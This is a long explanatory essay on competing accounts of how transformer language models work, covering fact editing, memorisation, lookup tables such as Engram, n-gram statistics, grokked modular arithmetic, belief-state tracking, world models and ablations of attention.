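Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model had a large effect at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore edited the second matrix $W$ of one such layer. Let $k$ be the layer's hidden activations at that token, and $v$ an output that makes the model answer "Rome". Their edit is

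$$W' = W + \frac{C^{-1}k^{\top}\,(v - kW)}{k\,C^{-1}k^{\top}},$$

where $C$ records how hidden activations vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying by $k$ gives $kW' = v$, so the layer now produces the new output for the Eiffel Tower. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the change small for activations that are common elsewhere. Here the key is the whole pattern of hidden activations, so the edit changes the values of many units at once. A follow-up method made thousands of edits to one model.

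In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that the tracing procedure barely predicts where such edits work, although the edits' success had seemed to confirm that those layers store facts. Across many facts, the effect of restoring a layer's vectors was almost unrelated to the success of an edit at that layer, and edits often worked well in layers that the tracing had given no reason to choose.

One likely reason is that all layers write to the same residual stream. An edited layer can add enough evidence for "Rome" to outweigh what the other layers supply, even if the original fact was stored somewhere else. So a successful edit shows that a layer can supply a fact, but it is poor evidence that the model had stored the fact there.

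### Recent work on memorised text

Swapping weights between two versions of a model can show more directly where the model stores information. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, which a model can only memorise. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones, and by the end the models had forgotten the originals. They then took a one-layer model, kept its final attention weights and put back the feed-forward weights from before the switch. It recalled the old sequences better than chance without further training, so the feed-forward weights must have held information about particular sequences.

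Attention had a different role, equivalent to building the key in a lookup table. A simple classifier could identify which sequence the model was processing with more than 80 per cent accuracy from the attention output, but well under 50 per cent from the feed-forward output. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention identifies the sequence and the feed-forward layer supplies the next bit.

After the switch, their models also memorised the new random sequences faster than they had memorised the first set, and the largest one-layer model memorised some after one exposure. An ordinary lookup table doesn't become easier to fill as it fills up. Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to attention heads that had learned to represent any sequence in a form the feed-forward layer could use.

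Memorised real text is harder to separate from the rest of the model. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models with and without some inserted passages, producing pairs of models that differed in little else. For the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, they examined about 2,000 tokens from memorised passages. Its counterpart, which had never seen the passages, correctly predicted about a quarter of these tokens.

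For the other tokens, they transplanted internal vectors from the model that had memorised the text into the one that had not. Some transplants made the second model produce the next memorised token. In most layers, more than half of these successful transplants still worked when the second model used its own weights for that layer. Much of the computation that reproduces a memorised passage is therefore the same computation that handles ordinary text.

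This affects attempts to delete memorised text. Huang and colleagues tested three methods of making a model forget a passage. Afterwards, slightly different prompts recovered on average 10 to 15 more tokens of it than the original prompt did. Deleting a row from a lookup table would not leave its content available under other keys.

The two studies are compatible. Random bits have no structure, so a model has to store every one of them. With natural text, it can store the few surprising choices and reconstruct the rest from the general patterns of language it has learned.

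### What happens when a model gets a real table?

Researchers have also given language models explicit tables. If ordinary transformers already worked as efficient lookup tables, these additions should bring little benefit.

The simplest version is the nearest-neighbour language model, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2019. They took a trained transformer and ran it over its training text. For each of the 103 million tokens, they stored the vector that the model had computed for the preceding context as a key, and the token itself as the value. To predict a new token, the system finds the stored contexts nearest to the current one, turns their values into a distribution $p_{\text{near}}$, with more weight for closer contexts, and mixes it with the model's own prediction:

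$$p = \lambda\,p_{\text{near}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, adding the table lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. The table covered the same text the model was trained on, so the model had not retained everything useful in that text. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a transformer until it had memorised the text completely. Mixing its predictions into the original model's lowered perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the table on the same validation text. The transformer had enough capacity to memorise the training text, but its memorisation helped much less with new text than explicit neighbours did.

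This method is close to Shalizi's sketch of a model that searches its training text for similar contexts. But the transformer does the difficult part of the prediction before the lookup, when it determines which contexts are similar. Two passages with hardly a word in common may be close neighbours.

Memory layers put the table inside the network and train it with the other weights. Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow, so in 2019 Lample and colleagues built each key from two halves. With 1,000 options for each half, there are a million keys, but the layer needs only 2,000 comparisons to find the best candidates. In 2024 Berges and colleagues scaled such layers to 128 billion parameters. Their models outperformed ordinary ones that used more than twice as much computation, and the gains were largest on factual questions.

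### Engram and the best split between table and computation

DeepSeek's Engram uses a table whose entries the model can find without any computation in its layers. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary transformers waste their early layers on reconstructing fixed phrases. They cite an analysis of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". After two layers, the vector for "Wales" represented only the country. It came to represent a royal title over the next few layers, and didn't represent Diana herself until the sixth.

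Engram works as follows at each token:

1. Replace each token with a standard form, so that variants such as "Apple" and "apple" count as the same.
2. Take the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two separate phrases.
3. Apply eight hash functions to each phrase. A hash function turns a phrase into a row number in a fixed, scrambled way, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row.
4. Join the 16 rows into one vector $e$.
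5. Multiply a projection of $e$ by a gate between 0 and 1, which is high when $e$ fits the token's current vector, and add the result to the residual stream.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows in advance from cheap memory. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed text generation by less than 3 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the best split between the table and the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. They fixed the total number of parameters and the computation per token, and varied how they divided the spare parameters, those that a given token doesn't use. The loss was lowest with 20 to 25 per cent of the spare parameters in the table. In models with 9.9 billion parameters, it fell from 1.7248 without a table to 1.7109, which lowers perplexity by about 1.4 per cent. With about 60 per cent in the table, the loss was similar to that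 with no table, and with more it was higher. The optimum was nearly the same at the two model sizes they tried. If prediction were mostly lookup, the optimum should have been much closer to a pure table.

They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens. One had 72 selectable experts per layer, and the other had 55 and a table with 5.7 billion parameters:

| Test | Without table | With table | Gain |
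|---|---|---|---|
| CCPM (classical Chinese poetry) | 79.6 | 87.1 | 7.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

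The table raised scores on several reasoning tests more than on the two tests of plain factual recall, although one might expect it to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table takes over work from the early layers. The vectors after layer 5 of the model with the table were most similar to those after about layer 12 of the model without it, as if the network had become deeper. The table may also have left attention more capacity for distant text. After extra training on long texts, the model with the table scored 97.0 on a test of finding several items in a long text, against 84.2 for the model without it, even though the versions compared had the same loss before that training.

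This explanation is plausible, but similar vectors don't prove that the saved layers caused the gains in reasoning. The smaller differences may also be noise. On HumanEval, for example, a version with a table more than three times as large scored only 38.4.

### Mixed results since Engram

Several later models use similar tables. *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among them, and *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model for text and images with a table of about 8 billion values. That model skips the table at image positions, because the hash function turns sequences of words into row numbers and parts of an image aren't words.

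The table doesn't always help. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) added a table to each of two language models, with 2.9 and 10.2 billion parameters, and training closed the gates almost completely. Deleting the larger table, which had 1.77 billion parameters, changed the loss on held-out text by less than 0.001. Vollmer suspects that earlier layers already combined neighbouring tokens, which made the table redundant, and that too many phrases shared rows. The failure may not be typical, because one person ran the project and a configuration error caused the attention matrices to be trained with an unintended optimiser.

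Other work casts doubt on whether shared rows are the problem. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) cites a study that gave the most frequent phrases their own rows and found no improvement at an equal parameter count. It also cites evidence that such tables help with some scientific reasoning problems and harm others. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) got better results by making entries share more. It builds the entries for phrases of different lengths from common components, and enlarging these components lowered the loss more consistently than adding separate hash tables did. So isolated entries are not the best way to store even short fixed phrases.

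### What lookup describes well

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in their trained model, which shows what the model used it for. The model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text the model is given. Switching off a part that the model was trained with can exaggerate its importance, but the difference between the two kinds of test is large.

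With its table disabled, the model kept 29 per cent of its TriviaQA score, or about 15 points, whereas the model trained without a table scored 48.8. Training evidently stores facts in a table if there is one, and in other weights if there isn't. This supports the lookup view of factual recall, since a plain table can handle much of it. The lookup view also fits names and set phrases, where Engram's gates were most open. Retrieval is also a good description of exact copying from the context, although induction heads apply a general rule to entries that the model has just computed.

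Lookup is a poor description of reading comprehension and of learning a task from examples, because the answer to a new case isn't stored anywhere. It also doesn't explain how a model compares two things it has never seen together. The model can do this by taking a product of their vectors, without a stored entry for the pair. Lookup also explains little about how a model selects what to retrieve. The nearest-neighbour model needed a whole transformer to compute its keys, and the models that memorised random bits needed attention to identify the sequence.

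Some questions need several lookups in a row. To name the birthplace of the author of *Frankenstein*, a model can first retrieve Mary Shelley and then use her name as the key for London. Such chains can do far more than what people usually mean by a lookup table. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, only consults a small fixed table and updates its memory at each step, but the result of one step determines which row it consults next.

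## Is a transformer only a model of word statistics?

The lookup-table view is about how a model stores what it has learned. The purely statistical view is about what it has learned, and people who hold it may mean any of three things:

- The training signal is statistical: training only rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next.
- The predictions follow from short-range word counts, so anyone who knew how often short sequences of words occur in the training text could reproduce them.
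- The model represents nothing of the process behind the text, such as the rules of a game or the layout of a city.

The claim about the training signal is true of every language model in its basic training, but it does not determine how a model computes its probabilities. A program that predicted tables of planetary positions by simulating gravity would lower the same loss. Researchers can test the claim about word counts by comparing a model's predictions with the counts. They can test the claim about representation only where they know the process that generated the data, and even then they may look for the wrong representation.

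Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the view its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Their paper was mainly about the risks of ever larger models and did not claim that short-range counts would reproduce a model's predictions. They held that meaning depends on what a speaker intends to communicate, and experiments on a model's internal vectors don't measure that intent.

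### Markov models and the even process

Shalizi states the view more precisely: a language model is a finite-order Markov model. Its next-token probabilities depend only on the last $k$ tokens, where $k$ is the maximum context length:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{t-k+1}, \dots, x_t).$$

This limits a model's memory, but not what it can compute from the text in its context window. Similarly, a chess program that chooses its move from the current position alone has no memory of earlier positions, but it may still search millions of continuations.

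Some simple sources are beyond any finite-order Markov model. Shalizi's example is the even process, which has two states:

- In state A, it tosses a coin. It either emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B.
- In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A.

The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length, so the sequence 010 never occurs. A predictor needs only one bit of memory, to track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. If the number is odd, the next symbol must be 1. If it is even, 0 and 1 are equally likely.

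A Markov model of order 10 can work this out from the last ten symbols unless all of them are 1s. That happens at one position in 32, and the best the model can then do is give 1 a probability of 2/3. With order 1,000, it happens at about one position in $10^{150}$, so the failure has no practical effect. Shalizi emphasises that a Markov model makes much poorer use of the same data than the two-state description. The Markov model improves by adding longer contexts, each with its own rule, while the two-state description is tiny.

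That criticism applies more to a model that looks up each context in a table than to a transformer, whose layers can apply one rule to many contexts. For example, an attention head could find the last 0, and later layers could check whether its distance from the current position is odd or even. Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar when it measures the distance from the last line break. This doesn't show that training would find such a rule for the even process. Shalizi says he has no idea what the limits of Markov models mean in practice, and wishes someone would investigate.

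### A giant Lempel–Ziv compressor

Shalizi also proposes an experiment to find out what an older statistical method could do with the same resources. It relies on the fact that every reasonable compressor defines a language model. If a compressor needs $\ell(x)$ bits for a text $x$, then the probability that the next symbol is $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = 2^{-(\ell(xa)-\ell(x))}.$$

A symbol that adds 3 bits, for example, has a probability of 1/8.

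Lempel–Ziv compression is the basis of programs such as gzip. One version reads a text once and splits it into phrases, where each phrase is the shortest one not yet in its dictionary. For example, it splits ABABABABA into A, B, AB, ABA and BA. Every phrase longer than one symbol is an earlier phrase plus one symbol, so the compressor needs to record only a reference to the earlier phrase and the added symbol. Given enough text from a source with stable statistics, it compresses as well as any method can.

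The experiment would give a Lempel–Ziv program as much memory for its dictionary as a large language model has for its parameters, train it on the same text, and use its predictions in place of the neural network's in a chatbot. Shalizi expects the perplexities to be comparable, unless even the web contains too little text for Lempel–Ziv to reach its limit. He is more interested in how they would compare in other respects. The closest experiment he has found appears to use ordinary gzip, without the enlarged dictionary.

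If the compressor could also converse well, that would strongly support the claim about word counts. The history of Markov models gives little reason to expect this. Shalizi remarks that many people have worked on Markov models of language, with variable context lengths and various kinds of smoothing, and that none he knows of came close to current results.

### How far do word counts go?

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often predictions based on word counts match a transformer's. He trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and compared its predictions with those of rules based on counts from the same text. A rule can keep each recent token, drop it, or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words, another counts what followed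 "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog".

With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 such rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, and checked whether both had the same most likely token. He also tested a single fixed rule, called backoff, which uses the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training text. The agreement on 100 new stories was as follows:

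| Rules available | Up to 1 token | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| backoff only | 30.0% | 48.7% | 56.7% |
| best rule that keeps the most recent tokens | 30.0% | 52.2% | 65.6% |
| best rule that keeps or drops each token | 30.0% | 53.1% | 71.1% |
| best of all the rules | 30.0% | 54.3% | 78.0% |

A different measure of closeness raised the last figure to 79 per cent. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, agreement was 68 per cent.

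The counts explain less than these high figures suggest. Nguyen chose the best rule after seeing the model's prediction, and without that choice the agreement was only 56.7 per cent. He calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, because they give no way to tell in advance which one will apply. Choosing a rule means selecting the relevant parts of the context, which is much of what a transformer has to do.

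Agreement on the most likely token also doesn't show that the model uses counts. Any two good predictors will agree on easy tokens, and this model's first choice matched the actual text 69.6 per cent of the time. If the rules matched each token with an independent probability of 78 per cent, they would match a whole run of 20 tokens less than 1 per cent of the time. The rules also use only the training text, so they can't copy a new character's surname from earlier in a story, as induction heads can.

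Short-range counts describe an early stage of training well. Nguyen found that the model's predictions first moved closer to all the rules. The predictions later moved away from rules with up to four tokens of context, but kept getting closer to those with six or seven.

Longer matches need far more text. Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches trillions of tokens for the longest match, with no limit on length. They reported that it correctly predicted the next token of human-written text 47 per cent of the time. Very long matches are reliable, but new text often has none. The nearest-neighbour language model avoids this problem by comparing vectors instead of words.

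Proofs found with AI in 2026 show that short-range word counts can't explain what current systems can do. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The training text could not have contained this proof, and Lean rejects a false step however natural its wording. Counts of short sequences can't ensure that a step follows from definitions thousands of lines earlier. But the proof doesn't show which property of transformer layers made it possible, because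 further training and search also contributed.

### Addition by rotation

Arithmetic is a good place to look for the process behind the data, because its rules are exact. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round at 113 as the hours on a clock do at 12. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon fitted these pairs, but it failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

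The trained model adds $a$ and $b$ as follows:

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, so each number becomes an angle on a circle.
2. Attention and the feed-forward layer combine the two angles through the identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and a similar one for the sine.
3. The output matrices give each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the correct answer.
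4. The model adds up these scores for five values of $k$.

With a single value of $k$, some wrong answer would score 0.998. A wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on others, so adding the scores makes the correct answer stand out.

When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the model's performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead improved it slightly. During training, the model first memorised the pairs, then gradually built the rotation method, and finally weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without regularisation, grokking did not occur. The same network can therefore start as something like a lookup table and end with a general method.

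*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which small changes to the training settings led networks to solve the same task with different circuits.

Researchers can also miss a method by analysing it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a small transformer multiplies modulo a prime by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, their product is $3^{2+3} = 3^5$, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the clean pattern of frequencies reappears, whereas multiplication had previously seemed to need a messy mixture of all frequencies.

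### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and they seem to use a related method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) covers three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. All three represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, the circle with period 10 encodes the last digit.

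To check that the models use this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted the fitted helix for one number into a run on a different sum. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the corresponding answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the number's full vector and 3.1 for a polynomial curve. They concluded that the feed-forward layers combine the helices of the two numbers into a helix for their sum. The exact method is still disputed. Nikankin and colleagues, whom they cite, attribute arithmetic in such models to many separate rules of thumb in individual units.

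Months are a harder test because they form their own circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, although it could in principle move six steps around the circle of months.

Feucht and colleagues transplanted part of the model's internal vector from a question about months into a plain addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, in more than 60 per cent of cases (counting answers exactly 100 too high), and never the name of a month. Transplants from questions whose answer was March gave different numbers when the sums differed, as with 3 and 15. Even when the model answered a question about months incorrectly, the transplant often produced the correct sum. The researchers also identified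 28 hidden units in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of the total, that carry out the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

The number 14 appears in neither the question nor the answer, so this is strong evidence against the view that the model only links words that often occur together. But the method has limits. On questions that go round the cycle at most once, the model was right 82 per cent of the time for months and 97 per cent for hours. Most errors came when the answer had to pass the end of the cycle. The model could not do modular arithmetic when asked for it explicitly.

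### Tracking a hidden state

To predict the even process, it helps to keep a probability for each of its hidden states. Before the first symbol, these are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. A 1 changes them to 1/2 each, another 1 changes them back, and the first 0 makes A certain. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row, then after a new symbol $x$ it becomes

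$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep track of such belief states. They trained one on sequences from a source with three hidden states, whose belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, inside a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the model's 64-number vectors to the correct belief states. The fractal appeared in the mapped vectors, even when they fitted the map on only 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

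Another source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. No two symbols are correlated, so counts of symbol pairs don't help predict the third bit. Many of the source's 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol, but the model still represented those states differently. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the distances between the model's representations, while differences in next-symbol probabilities accounted for only 31 per cent.

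In this case, a model trained only to predict the next token represented more about the source than that prediction required, which is reasonable because the extra information helps predict later tokens. But a linear map shows only that the information is present in the vectors, not how the model uses it. The experiments also used simple artificial sources, so they don't establish that language models similarly track the situations that texts describe.

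### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Studies using more realistic data have found some clear failures. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. The models nearly always predicted a legal turn. One trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and end points.

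A model can make legal predictions at a high rate while having learned very little. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding up to 1,000 discs, until all are full. A model that ignores the moves played so far and gives every column the same probability will almost always suggest a legal move.

They therefore devised two stricter tests. One takes two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The other takes routes to different places and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal from one but not from the other. They also forced random detours on the models, replacing each turn with a probability of 10 per cent. A perfect map would score 1 in every column:

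| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same place recognised | Different places told apart | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| shortest, with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The map reconstructed from the random-walk model's directions contained impossible streets and flyovers. Random mistakes alone don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions gave a much better map.

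A simple linear map could identify the current intersection from the models' vectors at least 91 per cent of the time, so the models had information about location but did not use it consistently. The training data also made a large difference. In the board game Othello, a model trained on championship games failed the stricter tests, while one trained on artificial games did well and coped with unexpected moves. Shortest routes and expert games may include too few of the possible routes and moves.

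### Kepler or Newton?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planetary positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, and then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The formula that best described the model's predictions was different for each sample of solar systems, and never Newton's. For one sample, it was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$.

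Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the input. The earlier model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin a random starting vector, so the starting vectors contained no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves as inputs and added noise during training to stop errors from building up.

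What the model learned then depended on how many earlier positions it received. With 100 positions, its vectors encoded the size and shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, the $R^2$ was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The model with the longer context had learned Kepler's description of orbits instead of Newton's, and it predicted more accurately.

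The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. For a small time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{F}{m},$$

where $r_i$ is now the planet's position at step $i$, $F$ the force and $m$ the planet's mass. A model that receives only $r_i$ and $r_{i-1}$ has to compute something equivalent to the force to predict accurately. Liu and colleagues also looked for information in the model's vectors and did not repeat the test of further training, so their result does not overturn the earlier one. It does show that a model without Newton's law may still represent the process in another way. Prediction rewards any representation that works on the training data, and an ellipse is enough for that.

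### Circles that come from word counts

A representation of the world can also arise directly from word statistics. Modell and colleagues left open why training would make the similarity between vectors reflect distance in time. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, supply a reason. How often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that months $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies, then

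$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} \approx C(\text{months between } i \text{ and } j)$$

for some function $C$. Each row of the resulting table is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines.

Word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from such counts, reproduce the main eigenvectors. Their vector for month $m$ therefore has the form

$$\big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \dots\big).$$

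The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes. The first two entries place the months on a circle, and the others add ripples like those on Claude's curve for line length. Years don't repeat, so the same reasoning gives an open curve for them. Karkada and colleagues proved these results for word embeddings and found similar shapes in large language models.

An embedding model still arranged the months in the right order around the circle when all the counts for pairs of months were removed. Other words also vary with the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December", and "beach" with "August". The time of year affects so many words that a model can recover it from them alone. The circle is thus both a product of word counts and a representation of the calendar.

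The theory explains less of what a language model does with context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. Counts of word pairs don't explain this change or how the model calculates with months. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle, but it reaches February by adding 6 and 8 (month 14 is February of the next year), using the same hidden units that add ordinary numbers.

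## What happens when parts of a layer are frozen, shared or removed?

Ablations are another way to compare the explanations, which differ about four changes that researchers can make to a layer before training. A dash means that an explanation predicts nothing:

| Explanation | Random fixed query and key matrices | Attention weights that ignore the input | Keys equal to queries | Values equal to keys |
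|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoothing | large loss, unless token vectors adapt | large loss | little loss | – |
| Low-dimensional geometry | – | – | versions disagree | little loss |
| Conditioning | trains easily | trains easily | – | – |
| Multiplied features | little loss | large loss | little loss | little loss |
| Regularisation of large models | – | – | – | – |
| Lookup table | large loss | large loss | little loss | large loss |
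| Word statistics | – | little loss | – | – |

Most entries follow from what each explanation treats as essential, not from published predictions. A classical kernel is symmetric, so if attention is a kernel smoother, setting queries equal to keys should do little harm. A dictionary needs addresses that are separate from their contents, a separation that *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the characteristic feature of a key–value memory. If word counts were enough, fixed weights that pass on the most recent tokens should do nearly as well as ordinary attention.

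The two versions of the geometric account differ on whether queries and keys can share a matrix. The layer that Yu, Buchanan and colleagues derived from compression uses one matrix for queries, keys and values, but Claude's method for counting characters needs different query and key matrices to rotate one curve against another.

### Random query and key matrices

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small Llama-style models with parts frozen at their random starting values. (Yihe Dong also led the 2021 work on rank collapse.) In one version they froze only the query and key matrices. In another, which they call MixiT, they replaced the attention weights with a fixed random matrix, the same for every text. The results on two collections of text and two retrieval tasks were:

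| Model | Log perplexity, FineWeb-Edu | Log perplexity, WikiText-103 | Retrieval | Chained retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 3.05 | 2.78 | 100% | 100% |
| frozen queries and keys | 3.16 | 3.07 | 97% | 97% |
| fixed random mixing | 4.08 | 3.73 | 11% | 49% |

In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of tokens and must then give the partner of one token. The chained version repeats this lookup up to 16 times.

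Freezing the queries and keys raised perplexity by 12 per cent on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, and by 34 per cent on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103. Dong and colleagues call this competitive. That is fair for retrieval, but the increase on Wikipedia is large compared with the 4 per cent improvement that Shazeer got from a gated feed-forward layer.

Still, it is surprising that the model works at all. The attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $x_iBx_j^{\top}$, where $B = W_QW_K^{\top}$ is now random and fixed. The model can't change $B$, but it can change the vectors. Suppose that

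$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that the querying token has the vector $(1, 0)$. Then $x_iB = (0, 1)$, so the token attends to whichever tokens have a large second entry. The embeddings and earlier layers can learn to write a large second entry into the tokens that matter. The model therefore still learns which tokens count as similar, but it stores this knowledge in the vectors instead of the query and key matrices. The frozen models even formed induction heads.

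Dong and colleagues also proved that, for bounded inputs, one layer with frozen queries and keys can approximate any continuous function of a sequence in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The proof treats the random heads as fixed features that training combines. It puts no upper limit on the number of heads required, so it doesn't show that a small number would be enough. In experiments, the frozen model's retrieval accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the number of pairs to search grew.

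These results are evidence against the view that attention works as a strict dictionary, in which training has to set the addresses through the query and key matrices. They are weaker evidence against learned kernel smoothing, because the similarity is still learned.

### Attention that ignores the input

With tokens as the rows of $X$, the fixed mixing layer computes

$$(I + M - \bar{M})\,XW_V,$$

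where $M$ is a random matrix that never changes and $\bar{M}$ contains the average of each of its rows. Every token keeps its own vector and adds small positive or negative amounts of the others. Because of the negative amounts, the layer is not a kernel smoother.

The model retrieved the right value 11 per cent of the time, while copying a value at random from the sequence would be right about 13 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues explain that fixed mixing is linear in the tokens, while matching a query to a key is not. This argument covers only the mixing step. The feed-forward layer that follows is nonlinear and could in principle recover the right value from the mixture, but it would need a vast number of units. The failure is therefore better evidence that fixed mixing is inefficient for retrieval than that it makes retrieval impossible.

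On other tasks, the same model matched or beat a standard transformer. It added ten-digit numbers with 100 per cent accuracy, against 98.6 for the standard model, and judged whether brackets were balanced with 96.2 per cent accuracy, against 95.8. It was also the best at telling positive from negative restaurant and shop reviews, with 92.6 per cent accuracy against 90.6. Much of a review's sentiment is clear from its words in any order, so the model can judge it without finding a particular earlier token.

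Dong and colleagues also measured how many of 262,144 random associations small two-layer models could store. This experiment included a version with frozen feed-forward layers:

| Model | Associations recalled | Bits per trainable parameter | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 100% | 2.98 | 790,400 |
| frozen queries and keys | 69% | 2.25 | 724,352 |
| fixed random mixing | 67% | 2.18 | 724,736 |
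| frozen feed-forward layers | 19% | 1.13 | 394,880 |

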